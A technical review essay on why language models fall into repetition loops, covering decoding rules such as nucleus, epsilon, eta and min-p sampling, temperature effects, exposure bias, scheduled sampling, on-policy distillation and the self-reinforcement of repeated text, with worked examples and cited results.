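The pure sampling results don't show that the model had learned to loop too often. Loops appeared in 0.22% of 5,000 texts, which is 11 texts, and the human rate would give 14. However, a model that matched the training distribution would give its own samples the same average perplexity as human text, and GPT-2's samples had nearly twice the perplexity. Pure sampling also used rare words slightly too often. These results show a learning error in the tail of the distribution, but not one in loops. I would not take this as proof that the model gave loops the right probability, because a text that keeps drawing odd words has many chances to break out of a loop before it can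 be counted.

Random sampling, not truncation, stopped the loops. Truncation made the random text readable, but it added a little repetition if the settings were too strict. With top-k sampling at k = 40 and a temperature of 0.7, a common combination at the time, almost 9% of texts looped.

The evidence for nucleus sampling over top-k is weaker than the evidence for truncation in general. With k = 640, top-k came close to nucleus sampling on every measure in the table. Both methods also scored nearly 0 on HUSE at first, because truncation gives most human texts a probability of zero, which makes them trivial for the classifier to identify. Holtzman and colleagues therefore mixed in 10% of the model's full distribution before scoring them, so nucleus sampling's 0.97 is the score for that mixture.

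### Why truncation works

Hewitt and colleagues explain the tail by the asymmetry of the training loss, which penalizes missing a real token far more than allowing for a false one. A model that cannot be sure which tokens are impossible therefore does best to hedge, by giving all of them a little probability. They describe the result as a mixture:

q(x) = λ p(x) + (1 − λ) u(x)

Here p is the true next-token distribution, u is a nearly uniform distribution over the vocabulary V, and λ is close to 1. Statisticians call this mixing smoothing. If p(x) is zero, only the second term remains, and q(x) can be at most about (1 − λ)/|V|. With λ = 0.8 and 50,000 tokens, that limit is 4 in a million. Any token with a higher q(x) must be one that people write in that context. On this account, truncation undoes the smoothing by estimating which tokens have a true probability above zero.

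The mixture is an assumption that nobody can check directly, because the true distribution p is unknown, but it explains how a model can have a low loss and still write nonsense. Hedging is an error in learning, but the training objective penalizes it only lightly.

The theory also implies that nucleus sampling cuts too much. In the "Donald" example, it discards every other Donald because one of them is so probable. Hewitt and colleagues propose two alternatives. Epsilon sampling keeps every token whose probability exceeds a fixed ε, such as 0.0009. Eta sampling lowers that threshold when the model is very uncertain, so that it can keep thousands of tokens after a word like "The". The threshold is

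η = min(ε, √ε · exp(−H))

where H is the entropy of the next-token distribution.

To test whether this affects repetition, they took the openings of 101 popular Wikipedia biographies and repeated the last three tokens of each opening five more times. They then generated five continuations of each and counted how many kept repeating. With GPT-2 Large, 47% did so under nucleus sampling, 26% under eta sampling and 23% under epsilon sampling. With the largest GPT-2, the rates were 27%, 12% and 11%. The added repetition made the next token so predictable that nucleus sampling often excluded every other token. Chen and Wang (2026) prove in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that a loop becomes inescapable under nucleus sampling when every token in it has probability at least p.

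The test is artificial, and it compares rules at settings tuned for overall text quality rather than for equal strictness. Still, it shows that a rule can nearly eliminate loops in ordinary use but be poor at ending a loop that has already started.

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson et al., 2023) gives a different explanation for the tail. A model summarizes the context in a list of numbers, then multiplies the list by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token. In GPT-2, the list has around a thousand numbers and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The scores can therefore vary in only about a thousand independent ways, and if human language needs more, some probabilities will be wrong however long training continues. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

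Finlayson and colleagues also prove that a threshold can protect against such errors. Suppose the model never underestimates any token by more than a factor of exp(−δ), so that qⱼ ≥ exp(−δ) pⱼ for every token j. Since the probabilities add up to one,

qᵢ = 1 − Σ qⱼ ≤ 1 − exp(−δ)(1 − pᵢ) ≤ pᵢ + 1 − exp(−δ)

where the sum runs over all tokens except i. If the true probability pᵢ is zero, qᵢ can be at most 1 − exp(−δ), and a threshold at that level removes every such token.

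The theorem is correct, but its guarantee requires either a high threshold or a very accurate model. If the model gives every token at least 95% of its true probability, the threshold has to be 0.05. A threshold of 0.0009, like the one Hewitt and colleagues use, is enough only if the model underestimates no token's probability by more than 0.09%, which is hard to believe of any language model. The theorem allows for the worst case, in which all the misplaced probability lands on a single bad token. If that probability is spread over thousands of tokens, as in the smoothing account, a much lower threshold is enough. So I think the theorem works better as an explanation when combined with the smoothing account.

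A threshold also can't reject a bad token while keeping a good one that is less probable. Finlayson and colleagues do this using the model's output matrix W. If the model has minimized its loss as far as W allows, the true distribution p and the model's distribution q must satisfy Wᵀp = Wᵀq. Their program searches for a distribution that meets this condition, stays within the assumed error bound, and gives the drawn token zero probability. If none exists, the token must have nonzero true probability, so the program accepts it. In an example with three tokens, this rejects a token with probability 0.33 and accepts one with 0.17.

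They tested the method on four sizes of GPT-2 with MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely a set of generated texts resembles human text. At strict settings close to greedy decoding, adding the matrix condition to eta sampling raised the score by about two points at every size. Results at the usual settings were mixed, and human judges preferred the new method by only 48% to 47% when comparing text generated at the strict setting. These results are modest evidence that the bottleneck causes some of the errors, but they do not show that it causes most of them.

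### Later rules

Locally typical sampling applies the typicality criterion of Meister and colleagues at each step. As Hewitt and colleagues define it, the rule sorts tokens by

| H + log q(x) |

the distance between a token's information content and the entropy H, and keeps the closest ones until their total probability reaches a chosen level. In the six-token example, H is 1.43, and the order begins with the tokens at 0.25, 0.15 and 0.45. At a level of 0.9 the rule keeps the same four tokens as nucleus sampling. At a level of 0.35 it keeps only those at 0.25 and 0.15, and so excludes the most probable token.

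Locally typical sampling does not help avoid loops when one token has nearly all the probability, because the entropy is then close to zero and the dominant token is also the most typical. In the test with planted repetitions, 56% of GPT-2 Large's continuations kept repeating under this rule, more than under nucleus sampling. Hewitt and colleagues attribute the difference to a stricter setting.

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p sampling, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the highest one. With a fraction of 0.1, the threshold in the six-token example is 0.045, and the rule again keeps four tokens. At high temperatures, its results differ from those of nucleus sampling. In one example from the paper, a sentence about a rainbow stopped just before the word for what was dispersed, and the model gave "light" a probability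 of 98.3%. A temperature of 3 cut this to 34.4%. Nucleus sampling raised it only to 38.2% because it still kept many other words, whereas min-p kept only "light" and "sunlight" and raised it to 80.9%.

Nguyen and colleagues reported better results than other rules across benchmarks and temperatures. These are their figures for Mistral 7B, a mid-sized open model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

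| Temperature | Nucleus | Min-p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36.1% | 35.2% |
| 1.0 | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 6.2% |
| 3.0 | 0% | 0% |

They also reported that people preferred min-p's writing. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, disputed both claims. They found that the original analysis had left out a third of the human ratings, those for sampling with temperature alone. They used the ratings to compare min-p with two other rules on quality and diversity at three temperatures, for a total of 12 comparisons. Min-p was significantly better in five, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests.

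Schaeffer and colleagues then ran GSM8K on nine models, each with and without instruction training, at 31 temperatures. When each rule had the same number of settings to choose from, min-p's best score was about the same as the other rules'. After Nguyen and colleagues objected to the format of the prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with another format, and min-p scored higher than the other rules on two models. In a blog post of the same title, Schaeffer (2025) adds that Nguyen and colleagues restored the missing ratings and withdrew figures on how many software projects used min-p.

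The revised min-p paper defends comparing samplers at fixed temperatures by arguing that users choose a temperature and keep it. The paper and its critics largely measured different things, and neither measured repetition loops. Min-p tolerates high temperatures better, but the table above shows that its best score came at the lowest temperature, where nucleus sampling did slightly better. I side with the critics on the larger claim.

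Contrastive search, which Su and colleagues proposed in 2022, does not draw at random at all. It takes the k most probable tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

(1 − α) q(v) − α maxⱼ s(v, xⱼ)

where s is the similarity between the model's internal representation of the candidate v and that of an earlier token xⱼ, and α sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose α is 0.6, one candidate has probability 0.7 and similarity 0.95, and another has probability 0.2 and similarity 0.4. The first scores −0.29 and the second −0.16, so the less probable token wins. Chen and Wang group this rule with the repetition penalties, which discourage the reuse of tokens directly.

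### Loops and temperature

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured how loops disappear as temperature rises. Under greedy decoding, the smallest GPT-2 model and Pythia-160M, another small open model, each ended in a loop on 37 of 40 prompts. Farid then sampled three 200-token texts per prompt at a range of temperatures. At 0.3, 68% of GPT-2's texts and 74% of Pythia's ended in a loop. At 0.5 the rates were 27% and 48%, at 0.7 they were at most 6%, and from 0.9 upwards no texts did.

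As temperature rose, texts became incoherent almost as soon as they stopped being repetitive. Farid called a text repetitive if it had more repeated four-token spans than 95% of human texts, and incoherent if a separate model found it less predictable than 90% of human texts. The share of texts with neither fault peaked at a temperature of 0.8, at 82% for GPT-2 and 71% for Pythia, and was below 25% at both 0.6 and 0.9. Since these cut-offs would fail up to 15% of human texts, 82% is near the maximum. For a few prompts, no temperature avoided both faults. Both measures are crude. For example, an unpredictable text may still make sense.

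Among Pythia models of up to a billion parameters, larger models needed a higher temperature to escape a loop but had a wider range of usable temperatures. Developers of reasoning models also recommend a middle range. According to Farid, DeepSeek advises 0.5 to 0.7 for its R1 model to avoid both endless repetition and incoherence.

Some physicists describe the change as a phase transition, like the one in which a heated magnet loses its magnetism. In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024) generated texts from Pythia-160M without truncation and replaced each word with its part of speech. They measured how strongly a proper noun at one position predicts another later in the text. At a temperature of 0.4, this correlation levelled off above zero as the distance between the positions grew, as it would in a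 text that repeats indefinitely. At 1.6 it fell quickly to zero. Near 1 it fell slowly, following a power law, as it does in human text.

At temperatures below about 1, the total correlation kept growing as the text got longer, but at higher temperatures it stopped growing. Nakaishi and colleagues interpret this as a transition between a repetitive phase and an incomprehensible one, and conjecture that human language lies near the boundary. They found the same pattern in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and in models of five other languages.

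As further support, they note that Pythia's perplexity on human text was lowest at a temperature of 1. I don't find that persuasive, because training minimizes the loss at that temperature. The pattern of correlations is better evidence, but it is less clear that it shows a true phase transition. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the temperatures at which output changes depend strongly on the prompt. It suggests that one such change, near 0.5, may be a gradual crossover, because a model that draws words by frequency alone shows it too.

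The two sets of measurements also seem to disagree about the temperature at which loops disappear, which is roughly 0.7 in Farid's and 1 in Nakaishi and colleagues'. Text length probably explains part of the difference, because Farid counted exact loops in 200 tokens, while a phase transition is defined for texts of unlimited length. If Nakaishi and colleagues are right, any temperature below 1 eventually leads to repetition, and current models seldom show it because their answers end first. Farid's fits to runs of 320 tokens instead imply that every loop eventually ends at any temperature above zero, but neither experiment used texts long enough to settle the question.

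With the same parameters, a model can loop on nearly every prompt or on almost none, depending on the decoding rule. Much of the looping under greedy decoding is therefore due to the rule. But changing the rule after a loop has begun is less effective. Farid tried raising the temperature whenever GPT-2 started to loop. At a base temperature of 0.3, this cut the share of texts ending in a loop from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive. In another test, at 0.5, Farid deleted each loop back to its first token and sampled again from there. No exact loops remained, but 91% were still repetitive texts.

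## Exposure bias: training on human text, generating from one's own

Once GPT-2 had begun to loop, Farid's attempts to rescue the text mostly failed. One possible reason is exposure bias, since the model was never trained to continue from its own mistakes. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) warned in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* that an early mistake becomes part of the context, which can then differ from anything in training and lead to more mistakes. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named the problem "exposure bias" in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*.

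The hypothesis implies that a model predicts less accurately after its own text than after human text, and that this gap grows as the generated text gets longer. A model that had learned the training distribution perfectly would have neither problem, because its samples would be indistinguishable from human text. Exposure bias can therefore only magnify existing errors in what the model learned.

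### How fast errors can compound

Robotics researchers met the problem earlier. In imitation learning, a program learns a task such as driving by copying an expert's recorded choices, and a small steering error can take the car somewhere the expert never drove. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the standard bound. Suppose the program errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert meets, and that a step costs at most 1. Then over T steps

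J(program) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost. The chance that the program has left the expert's path by step t is at most tε, and after leaving it the program may get everything wrong. Adding up tε over all T steps gives about T²ε/2, which is within the bound.

For text, let ε be 0.001, or one wrong token in a thousand after human-written contexts. The expected number of wrong tokens then depends heavily on what happens after a mistake:

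| After a mistake | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The model carries on as if nothing had happened | 0.1 | 1 |
| Every token is wrong until a second mistake cancels the first | 4.7 | 284 |
| Every later token is wrong | 4.9 | 368 |
| Upper bound, T²ε | 10 | 1,000 |

The second row uses a formula that Ross and colleagues take from an example by Kääriäinen. Under this formula, a text ten times as long contains sixty times as many errors. At 1,000 tokens the bound is uninformative, because it would hold even if every token were wrong. The quadratic growth applies to the number of wrong tokens, while the chance of any error is at most Tε, which grows in proportion to length.

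How fast errors accumulate depends on whether the model can recover from them. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, teaches recovery directly. The program acts, the expert labels each situation the program reached with the right choice, and the program trains again on all the labels collected so far. If the resulting program errs at rate ε in the situations it reaches itself, its extra loss is at most uTε, where u is the most loss that one mistake can add if the expert takes over afterwards. When an expert could recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows at most linearly with T.

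DAgger worked for a racing game and for Super Mario Bros., where an expert could label every situation. No such expert is available for text. A training text shows how its author continued their own words, but not how they would have continued a machine's clumsy half-sentence. Ranzato and colleagues make this point about earlier attempts to apply the method to language.

### Scheduled sampling

Bengio and colleagues tried to do without the expert, using a method they called scheduled sampling. At each position in training, the model is randomly given either the true previous token or one it has just produced. The probability of giving it the true token starts near 1 and falls as training goes on. The target is still the token the human author wrote at that position.

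On image captions, scheduled sampling raised the BLEU-4 score from 28.8 to 30.6, and the team's entry came first in a 2015 captioning contest. Training on the model's own tokens from start to finish lowered the score to 11.2. Swapping in random words instead of the model's own gave 29.2, so part of the gain came simply from training on damaged contexts.

Ranzato and colleagues noticed that the target word may no longer fit the context. Suppose the author wrote "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk". The fifth word of the original is "walk", so the procedure, though meant to remedy exposure bias, trains the model to write "walk" a second time.

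Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that the flaw is general. Consider texts of two words, and let k be the chance of keeping the true first word. If the model has learned the first words correctly, the loss is smallest when

q(x₂ | x₁) = k p(x₂ | x₁) + (1 − k) p(x₂)

The second term appears because the sampled first word is unrelated to the second word, which still comes from the original text. If half the texts are "New York" and half are "Los Angeles", and k is 0.5, the ideal model writes "York" after "New" only 75% of the time. A quarter of its texts are "New Angeles" or "Los York", even with unlimited data. As k falls to zero, the model learns to ignore the context. Maximum-likelihood training doesn't have this defect, since its loss is lowest when the model matches the training distribution. Huszár speculated that the method had won a contest because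 its developers stopped training before it reached the minimum.

Ranzato and colleagues' alternative, MIXER, starts with ordinary training, then gradually has the model generate more of each text itself and rewards it for how much the finished text overlaps with a human-written one. MIXER beat ordinary training on summarization, translation and captioning when both used greedy decoding. This is weak evidence about exposure bias in particular, because MIXER changed both the contexts the model was trained on and the training objective.

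Huszár thought that the contexts were the wrong thing to blame. In his account, models produce unnatural text because maximum likelihood penalizes them so lightly for texts that people never write. He argued that a better objective for a model meant to produce natural samples would be the divergence in the opposite direction:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

This divergence weights each text by how often the model writes it, so it heavily penalizes text that the model writes often and people rarely write. Computing it requires the human probability p(x) of each text the model generates, which is unknown. Both divergences are zero only when q equals p, but they penalize different errors most heavily when q and p differ.

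### Whether errors accumulate

For several years researchers proposed cures for exposure bias without measuring how much harm it did. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, measured it using the imitation-learning bound. They gave the smallest GPT-2 the first 50 tokens of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and had it write up to 512 tokens. A copy of GPT-2 with further training on Wikipedia stood in for human writers. At each position they took the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. If ε is the average divergence on human contexts and R is the total over T tokens of GPT-2's own text, the excess error is

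(R − Tε) / Tε

It is zero if the model predicts as well on its own text as on human text.

| Decoding rule | Excess error | seq-rep-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam search, size 5 | 70% | 0.81 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.94 | 49% | 0.22 |
| Pure sampling | 39% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 35% | 0.17 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |
| Human text | – | 0.03 |

The excess grew roughly linearly with length, so the total error grew faster than the text did. Perplexity on human text did not capture this growth. Across text lengths, log perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error on human contexts, but only 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own text. The first correlation is necessarily high because both quantities come from the same predictions.

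Errors therefore accumulate, but slowly. An excess of 61% means 1.6 times the error of a model with no exposure bias, whereas the worst case for texts of this length is several hundred times. The excess also seems to follow repetition more closely than unfamiliarity. Text sampled at a temperature of 1.2 should be less like the training data than text from pure sampling, yet it has less excess error. Text from nucleus sampling, which avoids unlikely tokens, has more excess error than text from pure sampling.

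Arora and colleagues argue that the decoding rule leaves ε unchanged, so better text under sampling must come from less accumulated error. But the causation could equally run the other way, with the rule producing loops and the loops producing the excess error. The pure-sampling row is better evidence about the model itself, because pure sampling adds no preference for likely tokens. Its seq-rep-4 is still about seven times that of human text. The comparison is imperfect, though, because GPT-2 was trained on general web pages rather than on these articles.

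He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, had already concluded that exposure bias was less serious. They trained a Transformer on Wikipedia and gave it a 20-token prompt followed by 20 to 60 more tokens, written either by people or by the model. The model then wrote another 20 tokens by pure sampling. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of human text should have been clearly better, and more so after longer contexts. Automatic scores differed by at most about 1%, and the gap did not grow much. After 60 tokens, human raters scored the quality of continuations at 3.61 out of 5 for human text and 3.59 for the model's text.

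Such scores are coarse, so He and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew the correct predictions. They treated one large model as the source of all text, trained a smaller one on its output, and compared the two models' predictions directly. The smaller model's predictions were only 1% to 3% further from the large model's when it continued its own text than when it continued the large model's text. Shuffling the words of the context widened the gap by almost 90%, but the smaller model's predictions improved again as it wrote more text after the shuffled passage. The paper appeared at a conference in 2021 under the title *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*.

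These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. He and colleagues studied contexts of up to about 100 tokens, and Arora and colleagues studied texts of about 500. If the excess under pure sampling rose linearly to 39%, it would have been only about 5% after 60 tokens. The two teams also used different divergences. KL can grow without limit when one model gives a token almost no probability, while the measures He and colleagues used are bounded, so a few very bad predictions affect them less.

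The larger difference for this topic is the decoding rule. He et al. used pure sampling and, in some tests, top-k sampling, because they didn't want a stricter rule to improve the contexts and hide the problem. That was sensible for measuring exposure bias in general, but it left out greedy decoding, where the loops occur. They found that sampled paragraphs recover, which is compatible with greedy text never recovering.

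Length matters in other tasks too. *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (2020) reports that human ratings of text from a likelihood-trained model fell as its outputs got longer, although its loss on human-written contexts was about the same at every length. Ratings fell less for a model trained with a different objective. The paper attributes the fall mainly to exposure bias. That is a reasonable reading, but changing the objective can affect more than how a model handles its own text.

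### Whether exposure bias causes loops

Errors can accumulate without causing repetition. Huszár described the usual result of a mistake as "a seemingly random string of symbols", which is close to the opposite of a loop. If exposure bias causes the loops, mistakes should come before them. In *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, Chiang and Chen (2021) examined the text GPT-2 generates before degeneration begins and identified mistakes there.

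The hypothesis passed a test it could have failed. The result must hold if exposure bias is the cause, but it could also have other causes. Sampled text is a problem for the hypothesis because it hardly ever loops, even though the model has to continue after many mistakes, including odd words from the unreliable tail of its distribution. An unfamiliar context is therefore not enough to start a loop. Something must also make repetition the most likely continuation, and the decoding rule must then choose it.

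One possible cause of repetition is that a span becomes more probable each time it recurs. Some of the tendency to repeat exists before the model has written anything. Welleck and colleagues found that their model's top predictions repeated recent words too often even on human-written contexts, where exposure bias can't operate.

Diffusion language models, which start with a masked text and fill in the gaps over several passes rather than writing from left to right, can also suffer from exposure bias. They learn by filling gaps in human text but generate by filling gaps in text they have partly written themselves. A lower rate of loops in these models would therefore not show that exposure bias causes loops.

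### Failures that begin in training

The compounding-error argument assumes that training produces a good next-token predictor, whose small errors do harm only as they accumulate during generation. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) distinguish compounding errors from a failure in which teacher forcing never produces a good predictor. If a model never learned the right next step after a human-written context, more training on its own text would address the wrong problem.

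Pipis and colleagues describe the experiment behind the distinction. Several paths lead outwards from a central point. The model receives the central point, a goal at the end of one path and a list of all the links between points, and must write out the path to the goal. Only the first step involves a choice, because each point after that has a single link leading onwards.

Under teacher forcing, the correct first point is already in the context when the model predicts the second, so it can find every later point by looking up one link. It learns to do this early in training. It never learns to choose the first point, which requires working out which spoke contains the goal. With five spokes, it chooses correctly about one time in five. The model is large enough to represent the solution, but training doesn't find it.

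The model goes wrong at the first step, before it has generated any text, so the failure doesn't come from compounding errors. Average accuracy can hide this failure. If a path had ten steps, a model that was right 20% of the time on the first and always right on the rest would have 92% accuracy on human-written contexts but reach the goal only 20% of the time. Under this report's division, this is an error in learning, because a model that minimized the loss would solve the task. Teacher forcing makes the error more likely by giving the model an easy way to predict every step except the decisive first one. Pipis and colleagues later adapted the same task to study loops in reasoning models.

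### Models that continue their own mistakes

Under the exposure bias explanation, a model does badly after its mistakes because they are unfamiliar. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found a case that fits the opposite explanation better. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The first turn was easy for nearly all the models, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller ones, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

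Sinha and colleagues then edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. They scored only the latest addition, so a wrong total carried over from an earlier turn did not count against the model. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even for large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

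A long record of wrong sums is strange, but it helps predict what comes next. In human text, a page of bad arithmetic usually comes from someone who is bad at arithmetic, so the next line is most likely another bad sum. A model that had learned human text very well would predict one. Sinha and colleagues similarly trace the effect to the model's search for the most likely continuation, an ability it also uses to learn from examples in a prompt. This would explain why increasing model size didn't help. On this reading, the fault is in the objective, because training rewards a plausible continuation and the user wants the correct total. The shuffled contexts in He and colleagues' study contained no such pattern, which may be why their model recovered.

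Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which reason before each answer, showed no self-conditioning even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to focus less on continuing the context and more on answering correctly, or that it may have helped that the reasoning from previous turns was no longer in the context. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models without a thinking mode, while asking them to check their work did not fully solve the problem. Deleting earlier turns does little to prevent a loop within a single chain of reasoning, because everything the model has written so far stays in the context.

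### On-policy distillation

Ordinary distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs. It has the same mismatch as training on human text, because the student learns from contexts the teacher wrote but generates from its own. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) restates the quadratic worst case for reasoning models trained this way. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a student that makes an early mistake the teacher never makes can drift further and further from what it saw in training, especially in long texts.

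In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies a probability distribution at every position of it. This removes the obstacle that held up DAgger for language, since a teacher model can score any context at all. It also makes Huszár's preferred objective usable. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) writes it as

KL(student ‖ teacher) = E [ log student(x) − log teacher(x) ]

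where E is the average over texts x that the student writes. The teacher's known probability takes the place of the unknown human one. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026), which uses the method to restore reasoning in heavily compressed models, traces it back through scheduled sampling to imitation learning. According to Fu, Huang and colleagues, developers of several recent models, including Qwen3 and GLM-5, report using it or something close to it.

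*Mismatch Matters* (2026) reports that loops arise even during this training, which suggests that a lack of practice on the student's own text is not their only cause. To see whether the teacher would correct the loops, the researchers collected student responses in which at least 30% of the tokens were repetitive, cut each one off 200 tokens after the repetition began, and had a Qwen3-8B teacher continue it with greedy decoding. The teacher continued the loop in 93% of cases.

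The objective then barely penalizes the student for continuing to repeat. If the student assigns the next repeated token a probability of 0.99 and the teacher assigns it 0.98, the penalty at that position is log(0.99/0.98), or about 0.01. The teacher has its own form of exposure bias, because it must score text that it would not have generated.

The point at which the teacher takes over may matter a great deal. Pipis and colleagues gave the teacher QwQ-32B a student's reasoning up to just before its final loop, and the teacher made progress on the problem under greedy decoding. That is one example with a different and larger teacher, so the contrast with the 93% is only suggestive. If the contrast holds, a teacher can show a student how to avoid a loop but can help much less once the context already contains 200 tokens of one.

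## Why a loop strengthens itself, and when it cannot end

A teacher model probably continues a student's loop because of self-reinforcement, in which each repetition of a span in the context raises the probability of another.

### Measuring the effect

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this rise in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a Transformer with 750 million parameters on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. They pasted a sentence into the context up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability of each token in every copy. With the sentence "I love oranges", for example, they would compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

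Write q(n, l) for the probability of the sentence's l-th token when n copies of the sentence already precede it. For a sentence of L tokens, the three measures are

TP(n) = (1/L) Σ q(n, l)

IP(n) = share of tokens for which q(n, l) > q(0, l)

WR(n) = share of tokens for which q(n, l) > q(0, l) and the token is the most probable one

TP is the average token probability. IP is the share of tokens that are more probable than they were the first time. WR, the winner rate, is the share of tokens that are more probable and that greedy decoding would now choose.

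Xu and colleagues used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from novels and 1,000 strings of random words. After a single copy, more than 90% of tokens became more probable in all three sets. All three measures then rose almost continuously as copies were added, before levelling off. They rose faster for real sentences, which were more probable to begin with, than for random strings. Greedy decoding produces sentences that are more probable still, so its output should be especially prone to the effect.

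People rarely repeat whole sentences back to back. Only 0.02% of the sentences in Wikitext-103 are consecutive repeats. But under greedy decoding, the model trained on that text wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" again and again. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has learned a shortcut of copying whatever followed the same words last time.

Speech models show a similar pattern. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) tested two models that listen and talk at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, into the models' recent output and counted how often it recurred over the next 20 seconds. More insertions led to more recurrences in both models. In one of them, the word that came to dominate a loop had already begun to appear more often before the loop started.

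### Whether the rise is a mistake

The 90% figure does not by itself show that the model has learned anything wrong. Suppose a writer copies the previous sentence with a small probability c and otherwise writes a fresh one. If a fresh sentence would begin with the same word as the previous sentence with probability f, the next sentence will begin with that word with probability c + (1 − c)f, which is always greater than f. Each further matching word makes copying more likely, so a perfect model of this writer would have an IP score of 100%. If c is 0.0002 and each word of the old sentence has a 25% chance of appearing at its place in a fresh one, every match multiplies the odds of copying by four. After seven matching words, the probability that the writer is copying is 77%.

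It matters more how high the probability of a whole further copy climbs, and even a steep climb can be correct. The following example is an illustration with made-up proportions. Suppose that one document in 100,000 repeats a single line forever, and that in all other documents each line is a copy of the previous one with probability 0.0002, about the rate in Wikitext-103. By Bayes's rule, after k copies in a row the odds that the document is of the looping kind are about

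0.00001 / 0.0002ᵏ

| Copies so far | Chance that the document is the looping kind | Chance that the next line is another copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 3 | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

A reader who has seen two copies should be almost certain that a third will follow. A model that learned this collection perfectly would show strong self-reinforcement, but pure sampling from it would produce an endless document only once in 100,000 attempts.

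The example also suggests how a search for probable text enters the loop. A copy of the last line has a probability of only 0.0002, but any particular new line is far less likely. At a perplexity of 12, close to what GPT-2 Large achieves on human text, a given new sentence of 20 tokens has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²², so the copy is the most probable next line. Greedy decoding chooses one token at a time rather than comparing whole lines, so it will not always find the copy. It is more likely to find it when the last line starts with words that would be the most likely opening anyway, as lines written by greedy decoding often do.

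Pipis and colleagues tested whether rare looping examples can have this effect on a trained model. They used a version of the path-finding task, in which a model must work out which of five spokes leads to the goal, but with wandering routes as the training examples. At each point, the route jumped back to the start with probability 0.3 and otherwise moved on. In a second version of the training set, one example in 1,000 only alternated between the start and the central point. They trained a Transformer with about 85 million parameters on each version, generated 4,000 routes by greedy decoding, and recorded the probability of jumping back at every visit to the centre.

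Without the looping examples, that probability stayed roughly constant however often the route had already jumped back, but with them it rose towards 1. Bayes's rule predicts this rise. An ordinary route completes one round from start to centre and back with probability 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, while a looping example always does. Six rounds in a row therefore raise the probability that the route is a looping one from 0.1% to more than 90%.

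This is good evidence that a tiny amount of repetitive training text can produce self-reinforcement, even if the model learns that text correctly. It is weaker evidence that real models learn self-reinforcement this way, because the task is artificial and nobody has removed every loop from a large model's training text to see whether the effect disappears. Xu and colleagues' random strings also rose in probability when repeated. No document contains loops of those strings, so the model must have learned something more general than particular loops. Pipis and colleagues later corrected an error in how their programs handled padding and retrained the models. The effect remained in this experiment but changed in strength in a related one.

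Models also seem to predict that the run will continue, rather than simply favouring the repeated word. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) put up to 30 copies of a word in the context. Immediately after the copies, the word's probability rose with the number of copies and levelled off at about 20. One clause later, in all 13 models tested, it rose at first and then fell as the number of copies grew. A human reader would probably also expect the word again during the run but not after the writer had moved on.

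### A model's own text as evidence

Under Bayes's rule, each copy is evidence about what kind of document this is. That inference is sound for a reader, because the author knew the kind of document and wrote accordingly. When a model generates the copies itself, no such knowledge lies behind them, but its predictions shift in the same way.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this a self-delusion and explain it with a game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who always knows where the prize is. When the model watches the expert open box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there. When the model has to choose, it knows nothing and picks a box at random. If it then treats its own choice like the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in the box it picked. The correct probability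 is still one half:

P(prize in box 1 | the expert chose box 1) = 1

P(prize in box 1 | do(choose box 1)) = 1/2

The "do" marks an intervention, a choice made without knowing the hidden fact. The choice can affect what happens next, but it carries no information about where the prize was.

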